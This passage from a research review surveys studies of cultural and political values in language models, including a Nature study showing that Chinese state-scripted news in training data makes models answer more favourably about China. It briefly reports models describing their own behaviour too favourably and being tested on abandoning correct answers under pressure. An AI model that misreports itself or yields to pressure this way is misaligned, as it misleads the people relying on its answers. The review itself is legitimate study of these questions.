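A change of tone moved Mistral-7B 2.41 units on the map, a distance comparable to that between some countries. This makes the model's nearest country fairly meaningless, but it has less effect on the finding that models lean towards self-expression. Mistral-7B started at 3.66 on the horizontal axis, so even a shift of 2.41 straight to the left would leave it at 1.25, still in the self-expression half. Random noise should also scatter models across both halves, but all ten models with a position were in the self-expression half.

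A model's answers can be very consistent and still be hard to interpret, so reliability alone proves little. Changes of tone moved Qwen2.5-3B by at most 0.11, and it didn't fail on any question, yet its position is so secular that it lies above the top of Nguyen and Ahmad's chart.

### When a model refuses

Twelve models and ten questions give 120 pairs, but three are missing because Llama3.1-8B and AceGPT-7B never answered certain questions. Refusals have no spread, so they could be mistakenly scored as perfectly stable. Nguyen and Ahmad left those pairs out, but the missing answers aren't a random sample, because the models refused some of the most divisive questions.

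Researchers can avoid refusals by choosing other questions, but this changes what they measure. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) passed over two questions that were more likely to trigger refusals and used one that drew none in 31,500 queries. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) compared models with European survey respondents and dropped from its main analysis any question that at least one model refused completely. One dropped question asked where the respondent stands between left and right, and another asked how often women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment at work. The human respondents also skipped these two questions more than any others (14.9% and 13.2%).

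Rewording a question to avoid refusals can add noise. Nguyen and Ahmad first asked about "the role of God" because AceGPT-7B sometimes refused the original wording, "How important is God". The reworded question had the highest median noise ratio of the ten, at 1.45, which fell to 0.95 when they returned to the original. A more careful approach is to count the refusals and repeat the analysis under different assumptions. *GYROval* (2026) excluded refusals from its main results, then repeated the analysis with each refusal replaced by the most common answer to that question.

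### Getting an answer and scoring it

Even when a model answers, researchers have to decide how to extract the answer and what to compare it with. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, put 143 World Values Survey questions to four small models in English, German and Czech. Libovický requested only a number in some prompts and step-by-step reasoning before the answer in others. The study also compared greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, with sampling, which chooses tokens with some randomness and is closer to how people normally use chatbots.

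One score was the mean squared difference between a model's answers and a country's average answers, with every answer scaled from 0 to 1. By this score, the United States and the United Kingdom are 0.009 apart, and Germany and Iran are 0.069 apart. A Mistral model that reasoned before answering was 0.022 from the United States with sampling, about as close as some Western countries are to each other. With greedy decoding, the same model given the same questions was 0.188 from the United States, nearly three times the distance between Germany and Iran. Tao and colleagues set the temperature to zero, which amounts to greedy decoding.

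The result also depends on which score is used. KL divergence, another common score, compares the whole spread of answers instead of the averages. Across all the tests, the two scores had a correlation of only 0.47.

Both scores treat each question separately, although people's answers to different questions tend to be related. Someone who wants religion to play a larger role in society is more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický therefore calculated how strongly each pair of answers was correlated, among people and across repeated runs of a model, and measured the distance between the two patterns. Countries were between 0.64 and 0.95 apart, while models were roughly 1.1 to 2.1 from people. The Mistral setup that best matched American averages was 1.62 from the American pattern, because its answers were more consistent with one another than people's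 are. The method may have encouraged this, since each run put all the questions into one conversation and the model could see its earlier answers.

Libovický found that a stable average took about 100 runs, and that most earlier studies had used between one and ten.

### Whether the answers predict behaviour

Even a perfectly repeatable survey would be of limited use if a model's answers were unrelated to the advice it gives. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, compared survey answers with advice in eight open models. They gave the models a long and a short version of a standard questionnaire by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which ranks ten values such as security, achievement and benevolence. They then took 104 real queries from chatbot logs and advice forums, each with five ready-made replies, and measured the probability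 each model assigned to each reply. Ratings from 681 people had established which values went with which reply.

The long and short questionnaires ranked a model's values similarly, with an average correlation of 0.74. Their correlations with the ranking from the replies were only 0.31 and 0.28. Song and colleagues think one reason is that it is obvious what the questionnaire items are testing. The models could usually tell which value an item was about, but hardly ever which value a reply was about. A model that recognises a question about kindness can give the kind answer without being any more likely to write a kind reply.

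The study also gives reason to doubt what prompting achieves. When told to answer as someone of a certain age, gender, education or political leaning, the models changed their questionnaire answers in roughly the way real groups differ. The probabilities of the replies showed no such pattern. Song and colleagues didn't test nationality, but GPT-4o's success at answering as a Jordanian could also come from skill at filling in questionnaires.

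Noise in the measure of behaviour may explain part of the gap. A model's scores for replies that express the same value were no more alike than its scores for random groups of replies, and a measure that noisy can't closely match any other measure. The probability a model gives a fixed reply depends on the reply's phrasing as well as the values it expresses. But the gap remained after Song and colleagues corrected for length. People's ratings of the same replies also showed a pattern, so the replies weren't meaningless.

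*Knowing But Not Doing* found a similarly weak link between the values models stated on Schwartz's questionnaire and the values behind their choices in dilemmas taken from Reddit, with a correlation of 0.32. For 47 Americans who did both tasks, the correlation was only slightly higher, at 0.41. The ten models, half of them Chinese, made almost identical choices, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 between every pair. Their average choices also correlated at 0.99 with the human average, so perhaps the models agreed because one option in most of the dilemmas was better advice, rather than because they share values.

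Unlike comparisons that find a large gap, *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) found that GPT-4o-mini's stated values were mostly close to its choices of action across 56 values and twelve countries. The gaps were larger for some values, including independence and choosing one's own goals, which are central to the individualism that other studies try to measure.

Models are poor at predicting their own behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, had twelve models predict how they would act in nine tests, for example how often they would abandon a correct answer under pressure. The predictions were stable when repeated, but their average correlation with the models' actual behaviour was 0.04. Questions about AI agents in general gave better predictions, at 0.16. The models also described themselves too favourably. A model can therefore give a stable answer that carries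 almost no information about how it behaves. The tests cover honesty and misuse more than cultural values, so this may not be equally true of answers about divorce or religion.

### Values in real conversations

Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, studied how Anthropic's model Claude responded to its users rather than to a questionnaire. They started with 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 that called for some judgement. A Claude model then labelled the values in Claude's replies, without any human reading the conversations, and found 3,307 values. The most common were helpfulness, in 23.4% of the conversations, professionalism (22.9%) and transparency (17.4%).

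The labels show how little of a chatbot's everyday work involves the subjects on the cultural map, but they don't directly test surveys, because nobody compared them with the same models' survey answers. The values Claude expressed also changed with the task. It tended to stress healthy boundaries when giving relationship advice and historical accuracy when discussing controversial events. In about a fifth of the conversations where it supported a user's values, it expressed one of the same values itself, which a survey with no user can't measure.

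Anthropic's follow-up, *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026), labelled 309,815 conversations with three newer models in 20 languages, accounting for the task, the topic and the values that users expressed. Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic, and leaned most towards rigour in English and Russian. Anthropic suggests that differences in the amount and kind of training text may explain this, which would fit default inheritance, but it hasn't traced the cause. The Decoder reported that a Claude model again assigned the labels, and that Anthropic couldn't fully rule out language bias. The model may, for example, rate a polite reply as warmer because it is in Arabic. The four scales also capture just 15% of the variation in values.

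### What value surveys can and can't show

With many wordings, repeated runs and a count of refusals, a value survey of language models can show:

- a broad lean that many models share, such as the one towards self-expression;
- whether further training changed a model's answers, if the questions and settings stay the same before and after;
- which subjects a model refuses to judge.

It can't show:

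- which country a model most resembles, if the result rests on one wording or one way of extracting answers;
- whether a shared lean comes from pretraining text or from post-training;
- what a model would have answered to the questions it refused;
- how it will advise someone with a real problem, unless researchers also test that.

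## Whether more capable models represent more cultures

Language models have become much more capable since GPT-3. If values simply came with ability, the models' answers to questions about values should have shifted in a predictable direction over the same period. A model that gets better at Danish might also answer more as Danes do, because it has learned more from Danish writers. Or all models might move towards the same values as they improve, because they learn from much the same web text. Comparing models of different sizes and generations can test both ideas.

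### Better Danish without more Danish values

Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, tested the first idea on nine models: Google's Gemma models (2 to 27 billion parameters), the OLMo models of the research institute AI2 (7 to 32 billion) and several generations of OpenAI's turbo models. They measured language ability with standard benchmarks in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. To measure values, they had each model simulate a survey of ten random people on a topic and write their replies. The prompt named no country, so its language was the only clue to who these people were.

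Another model labelled each imagined reply as for, against or neither. The score is the share of replies in favour, leaving out those labelled neither, so seven for, one against and two neither gives 7/8 = 0.875. The human score is the share of WVS respondents in favour. Cultural alignment is the rank correlation between the two sets of scores, which is high when the model and the population rank the topics similarly by support.

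The team then fitted a regression, which in simplified form is:

alignment = model's own baseline + a · self-consistency + b · language ability

Self-consistency is how well a model's repeated answers agree with each other. It needs its own term because more consistent answers correlate better with almost anything, even if the underlying values haven't changed. Each model family has a separate estimate of b for each language. A positive b means models in that family that are better at the language also fit its speakers' values better.

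For Gemma, b was positive in all four languages. For OLMo, it was 0.44 in Danish and 0.29 in Dutch, but close to zero in English and Portuguese. For OpenAI's models, it was close to zero in Danish and Dutch but negative in English (−0.24) and Portuguese (−0.30), so in those two languages the better models fitted worse. Each slope depends on only a few models, so the study provides stronger evidence against a strong general rule than about any one family.

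The language of the prompt mattered more than the model's version. In English and Portuguese, all nine models were closer to American values than to those of the other countries where people speak the language. In Danish only one was, and in Dutch none were. Rystrøm and colleagues suggest that text in a language spoken mainly in one country reflects a clearer set of values. But models' default answers already tend to resemble those of northern Europeans, so a model that ignored the language might still look well adapted in Danish. This default can't fully explain the results, because the models' answers differed between languages.

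### Do larger models converge?

The second idea has more support. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025), which studied how models value lives in different countries, found that models' preferences became more alike as the models grew and scored higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. It suggests that shared pretraining data is the cause. *Value Portrait* (2025) tested 44 models, most of which favoured benevolence, security and self-direction over power, achievement and tradition. Within a model family, the larger models had clearer preferences among these values, while the smaller ones scored about the same on every value.

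Less noise could produce some of this convergence. The correlation a researcher observes between two models is roughly

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

Suppose two models' real preferences correlate at 0.9. The observed correlation would be only 0.45 if each model had a reliability of 0.5, but 0.81 if each had a reliability of 0.9. Larger models could therefore seem to converge just because they answer more consistently.

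Agreement on a question asked on its own may also disappear when the model is given a task. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, had five models choose between pairs of countries or outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task at all. The implied exchange rates between outcomes, such as how many lives in one region equal one in another, shifted by a median factor of 2.47. Llama 8B, the smallest model, changed its country preferences the least, with significant changes in 15 of 60 comparisons. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed the most, with significant changes in 33 of 60. Five models are too few to establish a trend, but this is the opposite of what one would expect if more capable models had more fixed values.

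### Hofstede's questionnaire, from GPT-4 to GPT-5

Besides power distance and individualism, Hofstede's questionnaire scores a population on four dimensions:

- masculinity, which sets competition and achievement against care and quality of life;
- uncertainty avoidance, or unease with ambiguous situations;
- long-term orientation, which includes thrift and preparing for the future;
- indulgence, or freedom to enjoy life, as opposed to restraint.

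The 2013 version has 24 questions with five-point scales, four for each of the six dimensions. The formula for power distance is:

PDI = 35(m07 − m02) + 25(m20 − m23) + C

Each m is the average answer to one question. For example, m07 is about the importance of being consulted by one's boss, and m02 about having a boss one can respect. C is a constant that researchers choose so that the scores fall between 0 and 100.

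Luther and Brown (2025), in *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, gave the questionnaire to GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-V3.1. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic.) They asked in English and in Chinese, and told the models to answer as an American, as a Chinese person or as nobody in particular. They measured the distance between a model and a country by adding up the gaps on all six dimensions. They call a total of up to 90 a strong alignment and one of 90 to 120 a soft alignment.

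In English with no country named, the distance from the United States was 68.5 for DeepSeek-V3, 76.25 for DeepSeek-V3.1, 76.75 for GPT-5 and 86.5 for GPT-4o. GPT-4 was 191.75 from the United States and 127.75 from China. GPT-5, the newest OpenAI model, was therefore closer to American scores than GPT-4, the oldest, but it was less adaptable than GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which each came within 120 of both countries under some prompt. GPT-5 and the two DeepSeek models never came that close to China in any language or with any instruction.

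Naming China in an English prompt brought the six models closer to China than writing the prompt in Chinese did. Their average distance from China was 225 in English with no country named, 191 in Chinese, and 158 in English with China named. Naming China in a Chinese prompt gave an average of 177, farther than naming it in English.

### Twenty runs are not twenty people

Hofstede's manual requires at least 20 respondents per country, and Luther and Brown met this by running each model 20 times in each condition. But 20 runs of GPT-5 are draws from one set of probabilities, so they can't stand in for 20 people with different upbringings. More runs give a better estimate of the model's average answer but don't show how a population varies.

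They raised the temperature to 2 to get more variety, but this also changes the average answers. A model that would choose one of two answers 90% of the time at the usual temperature of 1 chooses it 75% of the time at 2. Some of the resulting score therefore comes from the temperature setting. Small shifts matter because moving the average answer to question m07 by half a step on the five-point scale changes the power distance score by 17.5 points.

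The constant C causes more trouble. Asseri and Asseri (2026), in *Calibrated to Whom?*, point out that nobody has published the constants behind Hofstede's country scores, so the distance between a model and a country is undefined. If a country's score is 80 and a model moves from 50 to 70 when told to answer as someone from there, it seems to have moved closer. If the constant were 25 higher, the same answers would give 75 and 95, and the model would seem to have moved further away. Luther and Brown chose constants to centre the range of their own results, so adding another model to the study could change every distance.

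The questionnaire's owners also warn against this kind of use. Geert Hofstede's *Values Survey Module* page restricts it to comparing matched groups from two or more societies. *Measuring Cultural Dimensions* (2021) adds that the published country scores come from the original questionnaire, not its revisions.

Asseri and Asseri avoid the constant by subtracting one set of a model's answers from another. They tested JEV, a model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text, and compared its answers as 12 Saudis with its answers as 12 matched Americans. Measured along the direction of the published gap between the two countries, the difference covered 87% of that gap in English but only 62% in Arabic. Even in English the match was rough, because JEV gave Saudis a much lower long-term orientation than Americans, while Hofstede's scores put them slightly higher. When no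 person was described, JEV's answers were closer to its American answers than to its Saudi ones, but they weren't very close to either.

### Naming a country in the prompt

The simplest way to change a model's answers is to tell it which country to speak for, and newer models seem to respond better to this. Tao and colleagues measured the average distance between each GPT model and 107 countries on the cultural map. When the prompt named no country, the distance was 2.39 for GPT-3 and 2.42 for GPT-4o, so the default answers had not moved closer to the countries in four years. Naming the country reduced the distance to 2.11 for GPT-3 and 1.57 for GPT-4o.

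Telling GPT-4o to answer as someone from a particular country brought its answers closer to that country's for 71% of countries and moved them further away for the rest. Its default answers were only 0.20 from Finland's, but when it was told to answer as a Finn, the distance grew to 2.43. Perhaps it exaggerated what makes Finns different from other people.

Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, repeated the exercise with newer models: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemini 3.6 Flash. They asked the models what share of a population would choose each option, which suits a comparison with survey data better than a single answer does. When the prompt mentioned only "a population of adults", the models' average error across the 40 countries was 0.49 to 0.62, worse than the 0.40 that would result from placing every country at the centre of the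 map. When the prompt named the country, the error fell to between 0.15 and 0.24, a reduction of 61% to 71%. The reduction for GPT-4o in the older study was 35%, but the change in method makes it hard to say how much of the improvement is due to the models.

These pictures of countries are somewhat out of date. On average, the survey wave that best matched a model's answers was 4.5 to 7 years older than the latest wave. Four of the five countries with the largest errors were in East and Southeast Asia: Thailand, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan.

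How the prompt mentions the country also matters. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, asked four models 101 WVS questions in 13 combinations of language and country, such as Arabic in Jordan and Spanish in Mexico. They compared four prompts: the question in the local language with no country, the same question from a user who says "I am from Jordan", an instruction to answer as if from Jordan, and a request to predict how someone from Jordan would answer.

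The score is the distance between the model's plain English reply and the survey answers, minus the distance under the new prompt. A positive score means the prompt moved the model closer to people's answers.

| Model | Local language only | User's country | Answer as a local | Predict a local's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
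| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Changing only the prompt's language to the local one made three of the four models slightly worse. Asking for a prediction worked best for every model except Claude, for which it tied with asking the model to answer as a local. Even so, the best prompt reduced GPT-5.4's distance from the survey answers by only about a fifth, from 0.343 to 0.270. That prompt shifted the model's answers by 0.261 but brought them just 0.073 closer to the survey answers, so much of the shift was not towards the people the model was supposed to describe.

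This looks much less impressive than the result on the map, partly because errors on separate questions can cancel out there. The scoring is also stricter. A single reply can't match a population whose members disagree, so some distance would remain even if the model knew the country perfectly.

The gains were largest for questions about religion and smallest for trust in institutions and democracy. For example, GPT-5.4 failed to predict how much Chinese respondents trust their institutions. By country, the gains were largest where values differ sharply from English-speaking defaults, as in Jordan, Egypt and India. They were smallest for Britain, Canada and the United States, and predictions for these three made Qwen worse. The models represent large cultural differences better than small ones, as GPT-4o did with Finland.

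Models built for a region didn't do better. On predictions for three Arab countries, the Arabic model Jais scored −0.022, while the four large models scored between 0.036 and 0.121. Jais has only 8 billion parameters, so this comparison is better evidence about size than about the value of local text. It suggests that general ability helps a model describe a culture, even one its developers didn't focus on.

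When Veselovsky and colleagues had models write short stories, naming the user's country in the prompt made the stories more alike and more stereotyped. Adjusting the models' internal activity directly also made the stories local, but with less loss of variety. Prompted stories can therefore show a narrower range than what a model has learned about a place.

### What a national average hides

Even a model that matched every country's average would describe many people badly. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* compared ten models with 50,116 individual respondents to the European Social Survey from 29 European countries and Israel. The paper scored each question by dividing the gap between the person's answer and the model's by the number of options, then subtracting the result from 1. A person who gave exactly the model's answers would average 1 over all questions.

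Swedes were closest to the models and Bulgarians farthest, with a difference of 0.090. Differences by religion, income and education were smaller but clear. Protestants were 0.051 closer to the models than Muslims, and people who felt most comfortable on their household's income were 0.039 closer than those who struggled most. People with more education were also closer. A model can fit Europe's averages fairly well and still fit its richer and better-educated residents best.

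The researchers checked whether countries differed only because they have different mixes of people. They reweighted each country's sample to have roughly the same mix of education, income, religion and other characteristics, and the gaps between countries hardly changed. Country alone explained 7% to 28% of the variation in individual scores, depending on the model, which was at least as much as 15 personal characteristics combined. Country and these characteristics together explained 28% to 43%, so most of the variation remained unexplained.

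The balance depends on which values the survey covers. On the questions from Schwartz's questionnaire, country explained much less for the GPT and DeepSeek models. The broader set included attitudes to political and social issues, which a country's media and politics may influence more.

This study also compared successive versions of the same models. The average score fell slightly from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 (0.591 to 0.581), barely changed from DeepSeek V3 to V4 (0.611 to 0.608), and rose from Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7 (0.703 to 0.745). The one clear improvement may have nothing to do with culture, because Claude Opus 4.7 often chose the middle of the scale, which keeps its answers from being very far from anyone's.

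### Knowing a culture's answer and giving it

A model's default values can be far from Jordan's, even if the same model can express values close to Jordan's on request. The simplest explanation is that a model learns about many sets of values from its training text, and something else determines which it expresses by default. That could be how much of the text came from each place, or what the developers rewarded afterwards. Default inheritance can still hold in a weaker form, but it has to explain why one set of values among many became the default.

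A good prompted answer doesn't prove deep knowledge, though. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* notes that models have probably seen the WVS questions and published results during training, so a model that predicts Jordanian answers well may be recalling those results. This would fit the finding that models do better at predicting answers than at role-playing, as well as their slightly outdated picture of many countries. Country prompting would then test factual knowledge more than values.

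Models also fail to use cultural knowledge that they have. In *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026) gave models conversations with hints about the user's country, such as the name of a French shop, and then asked for a temperature, distance or price. With two hints, the models identified the country almost perfectly but often answered in the wrong units. Telling them to work out the user's background first closed most of this gap, and closed more of it for larger models. These errors show a failure to connect two facts, the user's country and the units used there. Questions about values have no correct answer in this sense, so a model that gives a Jordanian user a Dutch answer about divorce might be making the same mistake, or might be doing what its developers trained it to do.

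Training that changes a model's default values can also damage its knowledge of other values. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to favour one side of Hofstede's dimensions, such as individualism over collectivism. The models soon chose that side on nearly every new question. With more training, they also lost the ability to argue for the other side when told to, and usually could no longer recognise which answer belonged to it. This fits the view that values and abilities are entangled, since changing the models' values also removed a skill.

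Dierking and colleagues briefly trained the Llama models, which by then almost never recognised or followed both sides, to identify which answer expressed which side. Recognition and the ability to follow instructions for either side both rose above 90% on new questions, but the models' default answers mostly stayed as the earlier training had left them. Some of the recovery may be practice with the format, because the two tasks used similar wording.

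## State media in the training data

Surveys of finished models can't show whether a lean comes from pretraining or post-training. To separate the two, researchers need text whose views they can identify, and a way to train a model on it while keeping the rest of the training the same.

Chinese news is useful for studying where models get their values because the government writes some of it. Central bodies, including the Publicity Department of the Chinese Communist Party, issue scripts that party and commercial newspapers then print. In *State media control influences large language models*, published in *Nature*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) used six studies to trace this text from web pages to training data to the answers of commercial models. They looked only at how favourably a model describes a country's leaders, institutions and political system. These descriptions are weak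 evidence of a model's views on divorce or religion, but their source is much easier to trace.

### Looking for the scripts in an open dataset

The team started with 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had linked to government scripts. They added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought, and called the collection state-coordinated media. Then they searched for wording from this collection in CulturaX, an open training dataset built from an archive of web pages. The Chinese part of CulturaX has about 189 million documents.

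To compare two documents, they counted the five-word sequences in each and calculated the cosine similarity:

similarity = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² · √Σbᵢ²)

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the numbers of times sequence i appears in the first and second documents. The result is 0 if the documents have no five-word sequence in common and 1 if they have the same sequences in the same proportions. The team counted 0.2 or more as a match. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One thought 86% of the pairs involved copying, either of one document by the other or of a shared source by both, and the other thought 95% did.

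Over 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part. The rate was about the same for documents that mentioned football or the weather, but ranged from 3% to 24% for those that mentioned particular political leaders, institutions or topics. When the team ran the same search with a similar number of Chinese Wikipedia articles, only 0.13% of documents matched.

Most of these matches are not reprints. Many of the documents were web pages that combined several pieces of content, and only some passages matched. Just 12% of the documents came from a known government or news site, although the team may have missed some sites. The ten sites with the most matches included a biotech company and a machinery manufacturer. Waight and colleagues think the matches arise mainly because official phrases have spread across the Chinese internet. If so, a developer who blocked every known government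 and news site would still keep most of the matching text.

### What commercial models had memorised

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so the second study tested whether their models had memorised phrases typical of state-coordinated media. The team picked 1,000 such phrases, each 20 words long, gave a model the first ten words of each and compared its continuation with the real ending. The score was the edit distance (the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other) divided by the length of the longer text. A score below 0.4 counted as memorised, so a model could get up to seven characters wrong in a 20-character ending.

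The five GPT and Claude models had memorised between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, rates at least as high as those for common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web text. Under a stricter limit of 0.2, about half as many state phrases counted as memorised.

Official language is full of stock expressions, so a model might predict an ending without having been trained on the article. To check, the team counted the different continuations of each opening in a sample of CulturaX. Only 6% of the state-media openings had a single continuation, compared with 44% of the ordinary ones, so the state-media phrases were harder to predict, at least by this measure.

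The researchers also tested the models on random three-sentence passages from 6,499 scripted articles that at least 30 newspapers had printed on the same day. The models completed 37 different passages closely enough to count as matches, including Xi Jinping's condolence message after the explosion in Beirut. This is good evidence that some of the articles were in the training data, but it doesn't show that the articles changed any model's views, since a model can recite a speech and still describe the speaker critically.

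### Adding state media to a model

The third study is the most important for default inheritance because the researchers chose the training text. They continued pretraining Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta, on Chinese text. Llama 2 had seen very little Chinese before, so it had probably seen almost no Chinese state media.

They made three versions of the model, each with a different set of documents:

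- scripted news, which the government had written;
- unscripted news from state-controlled media, matched to the scripted articles by topic, year and length;
- general Chinese web text from CulturaX, matched by length, without any documents that resembled state-coordinated media.

Each version received up to 64,000 training examples of at most 512 tokens, and the team saved a copy after every 6,400 examples. To save computing power, they trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. They then post-trained every copy and the original Llama 2 on the same 6,706 instructions and answers, nearly all in English. This step enabled the models to answer questions but taught them nothing new about Chinese politics.

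Each model answered 144 questions about China in Chinese, such as whether its courts are trustworthy and whether Mao was a great leader. GPT-4o compared each answer with the original model's answer and chose the one more favourable to China. The score is a win rate:

win rate = questions where the further-trained model's answer was more favourable / all questions

After training on 6,400 examples of scripted news, the model had a win rate of almost 80%, or about 115 of the 144 questions. A model that hadn't changed would score about 50%. The examples contained at most 3.3 million tokens of text, while ordinary pretraining uses trillions.

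A win rate shows how often the answers became more favourable but not by how much. A slightly warmer tone in every answer would give a rate of 100%. The team therefore also had GPT-4o judge each answer on its own, and found that scripted news increased the share of positive answers more than the other two sets did. The answers to one question, after all 64,000 examples, show how large the change could be:

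| Text added to Llama 2 | Answer to "Is China an autocracy?" |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, power is concentrated in the central government |
| Scripted news | No, it is a democracy with a socialist system |
| Unscripted state-controlled news | No, it is a socialist state with a hybrid political system |
| General Chinese web text | Yes, and the Communist Party leads its government |

State-controlled news did not always produce more flattering answers than general web text. When asked whether local elections in China are fair, the model trained on general web text answered yes and added, wrongly, that China has a multi-party system. The model trained on unscripted state-controlled news also answered yes, but mentioned that candidates need government approval.

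### Why all three kinds of text had an effect

All three sets of documents made the model more favourable to China, but scripted news had the largest effect. General Chinese web text had a smaller effect, which suggests that more training in Chinese was not the only cause. The unscripted articles covered the same topics in the same years, so the difference between scripted and unscripted news is the best evidence that the government's own text has an additional effect.

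The matching was fairly loose, however. Topics were as broad as business and finance or local politics, so two matched articles could describe quite different events. The government may script more of the stories that make it look good, in which case the choice of events matters as well as the wording.

The effect of unscripted news is unsurprising, since the state controls those newspapers too. The effect of general web text is harder to explain. The team had removed documents with recognisable state wording, but the remaining text still lacked criticism that censors had deleted or that people had been afraid to write. Chinese writers may also think better of China than English-language writers do, even without pressure from the state. Finally, Llama 2 was trained on so little Chinese that its original answers probably drew mostly on English text, and almost any Chinese text could have moved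 them in this direction.

The 80% figure combines the effect of training on Chinese text with the effect of the scripts. Only the gap between the three versions is evidence about the scripts' effect.

Waight and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B and reached the same conclusions. They also translated the few thousand post-training examples into Chinese, which weakened the effect of the scripted news. Commercial models go through much longer post-training in many languages, which might reduce the effect further, even if the company doesn't try to change the model's politics.

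The order of training probably made the effect larger than it would be in ordinary pretraining. The model saw the Chinese articles last, and text seen late in training tends to influence a model's weights more than text seen earlier. In a commercial model's training data, the same articles would be mixed in with everything else. The team acknowledge this and say the experiment shows a plausible mechanism, without claiming to know how strong it is in ChatGPT or Claude.

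### No test of ability

The team compared the three models on how favourable their answers were to China, but not on mathematics, coding or factual knowledge. The experiment therefore shows that a model can pick up views from its training text, but not that it gains abilities along with them. The further training may have improved the model's Chinese, left it much the same or damaged other skills.

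The three versions had the same starting point and the same amount of new Chinese text, but different political views. This may be because a model's views depend on which text it learns from and not on how much it learns, but that is a guess without scores from a test of Chinese. Equal scores would have supported this explanation by showing that the versions had similar ability.

The study's closest evidence on this question is a comparison of commercial models. Claude 3 Opus's answers about China were more favourable in Chinese than in English 88.2% of the time, compared with 68.8% for the smaller Claude 3 Sonnet. The figures were 84.0% for GPT-4o and 72.6% for GPT-3.5. Larger models may pick up more of what is distinctive in each language's text. But two pairs of models are too few to establish a trend, and the models in each pair differ in training as well as size. The figures also compare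 answers in two languages, so they don't show that the larger models favour China more overall.

### The same question in Chinese and English

The effect of the scripted news on Llama 2 depended on the language of the question. It was strongest in simplified Chinese, the language of the articles, followed by traditional Chinese and Japanese, and then Korean. These all share some written characters with simplified Chinese, and so some of the tokens the model learned from. English answers also became more favourable, but by less.

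If commercial models had learned from state media in the same way, their answers should be more favourable to China's government in Chinese than in English. To test this, the team asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages, including whether Xi Jinping is a dictator and whether the National People's Congress represents the people. They translated each answer into the other language so that each pair could be shown in one language. Nine research assistants then chose the more favourable answer in each pair without knowing which had come from the Chinese question.

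On the 70 questions about China, the assistants chose the answer to the Chinese version of the question 75.3% of the time on average. On 191 questions about other countries, they did so 52.8% of the time, which is close to chance. So they didn't prefer the Chinese answers about China just because answers in Chinese were more polite in general or sounded warmer after translation. Among the questions about other countries, the assistants clearly preferred the Chinese
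version on some and the English version on others, which the average hides.

The team then used language models as judges to cover more questions and four commercial models. Answers about Russia and North Korea were also often more favourable in Chinese, with no clear pattern for the United States or Britain. Using a model to judge politics is risky, especially when it may share the lean of the model it judges, but correcting the results with human ratings hardly changed them.

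The team also tested the models on real questions, taking 822 that mentioned Xi or the Communist Party from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All four models were again more favourable to China in Chinese. The team's sample suggests that only about 1.7% of WildChat's Chinese conversations concern Chinese politics. In nearly half of those, users asked the chatbot to write something, such as a school essay, and in about 30% they asked for information or an opinion.

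This language effect looks much larger than the one Wedgwood and colleagues found with World Values Survey questions, but the two measures aren't comparable, because a small but consistent change produces a high win rate and only a small change in distance. The text also differs, since official Chinese writing about the Communist Party is unusually uniform, while Chinese writing about trust or raising children is presumably much more varied.

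### Press freedom in 37 countries

The last study looked for the same pattern in 37 other countries, including Turkmenistan, Vietnam, Poland and Finland. Each was chosen because at least 70% of the world's speakers of its national language live there, which means its media can have a large influence on what is written in that language. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet answered questions about each country in its own language and in English, and a model judged which answer was more favourable.

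In countries with less press freedom, the models' answers tended to be more favourable to the government in the national language than in English. In countries with the freest press, the answers differed little between the two languages or were slightly less favourable in the national language. The pattern was weaker for questions about individual leaders, especially with the Claude models, which often avoided judging politicians.

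This is a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ in many other ways. Several have languages with much less text on the web. Models may be worse in those languages, or may have had less post-training in them, and so give blander and more agreeable answers. The team excluded languages that GPT-4o translated poorly, which reduces this problem a little. They also asked the models about the United States and China in each language. If the models were just more agreeable in these languages, their answers should have been more favourable to every country, but answers about the United States showed no such pattern. Answers about China were somewhat more favourable in the languages of less free countries, which could be because those countries' media also cover China favourably.

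English-language writers may be especially harsh about authoritarian governments, which could have made the English answers unusual. To check this, the team repeated the comparison with Spanish and with Chinese in place of English. The pattern remained in every case except for Claude 3 Sonnet when Chinese was the comparison language.

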